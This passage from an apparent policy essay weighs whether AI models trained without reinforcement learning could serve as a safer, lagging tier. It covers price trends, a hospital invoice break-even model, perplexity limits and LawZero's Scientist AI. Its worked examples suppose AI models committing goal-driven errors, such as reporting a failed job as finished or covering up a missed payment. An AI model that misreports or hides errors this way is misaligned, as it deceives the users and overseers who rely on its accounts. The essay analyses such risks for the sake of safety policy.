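The size and meaning of the speed-up are also disputed. METR, the evaluation group for which Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold figure, has since estimated a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found no matching jump in overall capability scores. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, a skill that can improve while the loss stays about the same. RL trains that skill, so the missing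 jump is a reason to think that a lower loss may improve a non-RL model by less than the line above suggests.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation of the speed-up, which is that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then got two years of improvements at once. Anthropic's loss fits this reading fairly well. It kept falling before 2026, and METR sees a less clear acceleration in it. A catch-up of this kind would lift a non-RL tier once, but wouldn't keep lifting it at the same pace.

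Better prediction also doesn't by itself make a better product. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Without RL, supervised fine-tuning alone would have to make that knowledge accessible. It may work well enough for looking up a rule but poorly for a task that takes the model hundreds of steps.

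### What falling prices do for an old model

Falling prices seem to favour users who can accept an older level of ability. Roodman and Bye compare the trend to a $50,000 car that costs $296 two years later. In January 2025, a version of o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents per question.

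But the price falls mainly because newer models need less computing to reach the same score. A user who keeps a frozen model doesn't get that saving and gains only from lower computing prices, which Roodman and Bye find have fallen far more slowly. If a hospital pays $100,000 a year to run a frozen model, then two years later a newer model with the same score could cost it about $600.

The hospital might still be right to keep its current model. At about $8 an answer, checking three million of the new model's answers would cost $25 million. If the hospital split that cost with 99 others, its share would be $250,000, more than it would save in two years by switching. A maker of non-RL models could also pass on some of the fall in prices by releasing smaller models with the same ability, but each release would need its own evidence. Where users insist on evidence, it soon costs more than the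 answers, whether the model is non-RL or a frozen RL-trained one.

### A break-even example

A goal-driven error is a harmful act that serves an aim nobody gave the model, such as reporting a failed job as finished because its graders used to reward finished jobs. Choosing the lagging model makes sense when avoiding such errors is worth more than the better answers:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L* > *V*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that the stronger and the lagging model, respectively, make a goal-driven error on a task, *L* is the loss from one such error, and *V* is the value lost per task because the lagging model gives weaker answers.

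The numbers in this example are invented. A group of hospitals uses AI to process supplier invoices. The stronger model saves $10 per invoice and the lagging one saves $8, so *V* is $2. Covering up a missed payment for a vital drug would cost $200,000. The lagging model is the better choice if it avoids more than one such error per 100,000 invoices, since $2 / $200,000 = 1/100,000.

The next table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger losses. It also shows how many checked invoices, all free of goal-driven errors, it would take to be 95% confident that the stronger model's error rate is below the break-even point.

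| Loss from one error | Break-even difference in error rates | Clean invoices needed | Cost of checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $25,000 |
| $200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $2.5 million |
| $20 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $250 million |

When little is at stake, the hospitals can test cheaply whether the stronger model is safe enough, and will probably use it if it is. When a single error could cost $20 million, even a very small reduction in the error rate would justify using the lagging model, but measuring a difference that small would be too expensive. The hospitals would have to decide based on how they believe RL affects a model's aims, and the experiments on o3 and Olmo 3 gave conflicting evidence about that.

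Counting ordinary mistakes favours the stronger model. If the lagging model pays the wrong amount on one more invoice in every 1,000 than the stronger model does, and each mistake costs $1,000, that adds $1 to *V* and moves the break-even point to about one in 67,000.

A guard shifts it much further. Suppose a simple program compares every payment with the bank's records, catches 95% of cover-ups by the stronger model and costs 10 cents per invoice. If the lagging model never covers anything up, it is worth choosing only when:

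0.05 × *p*₁ × $200,000 + $0.10 > $2

That requires *p*₁ to exceed about one in 5,300, nearly 20 times the original break-even rate. A good guard eliminates almost all of the market for a non-RL model.

The choice also depends on who bears the loss. If patients and insurers bear nine-tenths of the $200,000, the hospitals' break-even point rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If the difference in risk between the models falls between those two figures, the lagging model would be better overall, but hospitals would lose money by choosing it. Making hospitals liable for the full loss would fix that. So would an insurer that charged them more for using the riskier model, if it could tell which model that was.

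*V* stays fairly steady in a fixed task like paying invoices, but grows in a competitive task as rivals upgrade. If *V* rose from $2 to $8 in two years, the lagging model would have to avoid four times as many goal-driven errors to remain worth using.

### No rule makes rivals accept the lag

No rule requires every AI company to use models trained without RL, whereas every aircraft supplier is bound by certification. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. They can meet those commitments with RL-trained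 models.

AI companies have accepted some lag for safety, but only weeks of it. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that labs wait a set number of days after training a model before using it for AI research, if it would advance the frontier. Users of a non-RL tier would have to accept a lag of a year or more.

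One proposed limit could make things worse for the tier. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, who supports sharing the data, replied in December that perplexity leaves out everything models learn from RL. Of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 would have hit such a limit before o3, although o3 is more capable. According to Faisal, Kaplan also argued that a limit on pretraining alone could push labs towards smaller pretrained models with heavier and possibly less safe post-training. Lorica adds that labs could use the wait to look for better ways to train.

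A limit on pre-training perplexity would block the main way a non-RL tier can improve, while leaving RL unrestricted. Ivanov calculates that such a limit would at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his result for open models carries over. RL-trained models would then keep improving at half speed or faster, while the non-RL tier would barely improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the limit, because even an incomplete one would give people more time and could lead to a stricter one.

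Perplexity would also be awkward to regulate. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises the more ordinary difficulty that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If a model gives a word a probability of one in 16 as a single token, its loss is ln(16) ≈ 2.77. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, the word is just as likely, but the average loss per token is ln(4) ≈ 1.39.

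Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, whether they can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on capability after training would suit a non-RL tier much better. The strongest RL-trained models would reach it first and have to wait, while non-RL models could keep improving below it. Nobody has proposed such a limit for that purpose, but it would narrow the gap without regulators having to decide which training methods to allow.

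It is easier to imagine a narrower rule, in which a medical or aviation regulator demands evidence about goal-driven errors before approving an AI product for a particular use. If companies could supply that evidence only for non-RL models, every company selling for that use would have to accept the lag, at least until they could supply it for RL-trained models too.

### Who would build it

LawZero's Scientist AI is the most ambitious candidate for the tier. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists as of April 2026 and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. Training a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. Investors have put more money into the opposite approach. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that David Silver, who used to lead RL research at Google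 DeepMind, raised more than $1 billion in April for a company that has no product and wants to build intelligence from RL without imitating human data.

Bengio doesn't accept that Scientist AI has to lag. He told Wiblin that it could reuse most of today's data and techniques and might be more capable as well as more honest. Wiblin was sceptical because, if so, the companies ought to be investing more in it. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the leading companies were so focused on short-term survival that they worked only on small changes to the current approach. He said they could afford to try another approach, but it would take people and new code as well as money.

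That account fits what OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 from a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because post-training a larger one would have taken more experiments and data than it had time for. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, which threatened OpenAI's revenue. A company under that kind of pressure is unlikely to assign staff to a product that is weaker by design. Wiblin gave the example of a leading company that moves 20% of its staff to Scientist AI and falls behind its main competitor if the idea fails. He thought a company that was already losing might be more willing to gamble. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named such a company.

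Customers may not want a pure predictor either. Bengio acknowledged that the world is demanding agents, and he has extended his design to include one. The predictor would estimate the chance that each possible action achieves the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, and the system would use those estimates to choose an action. His published guarantee doesn't yet cover this agent.

Critics also object that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio said that the next year or two would go mainly to engineering, and that LawZero needed more computing power and more researchers. At 15 points a year, the frontier would move 30 points in two years, more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. That is a good reason to fund the research,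 but it doesn't settle whether Scientist AI would arrive in time, which depends on how fast LawZero can build a large model and how fast everyone else moves.

A plainer kind of non-RL model would be much easier to supply. Every developer of a leading model already makes a pretrained version before applying RL. To offer it as a product, the developer would have to add supervised fine-tuning, then test and maintain the result. If that cost $30 million a year, it would add three cents to each answer at a billion answers a year, but $10 at three million. The tier would therefore need a few large uses rather than a scattering of cautious customers.

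Smaller organisations could build modest models too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public data and published designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Anyone can use the data and designs, which helps a public body or charity that can't match the leading labs' research. But the experiments used less than a millionth of the computing used to train a leading model, so the gains may not hold at full size. Recent public text also contains a lot of writing by RL-trained models, and the makers of a non-RL tier would have to filter it out or explain why it does no harm.

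Open weights would spare AI models part of the supply problem that ends the life of old chips. A factory can stop making a processor, and OpenAI could retire GPT-4.5 because only OpenAI could run it, but nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are on users' own computers. A pharmacy could keep running its approved version for 20 years after the maker closed, but it would get no repairs and would have to supply the facts about every new drug itself.
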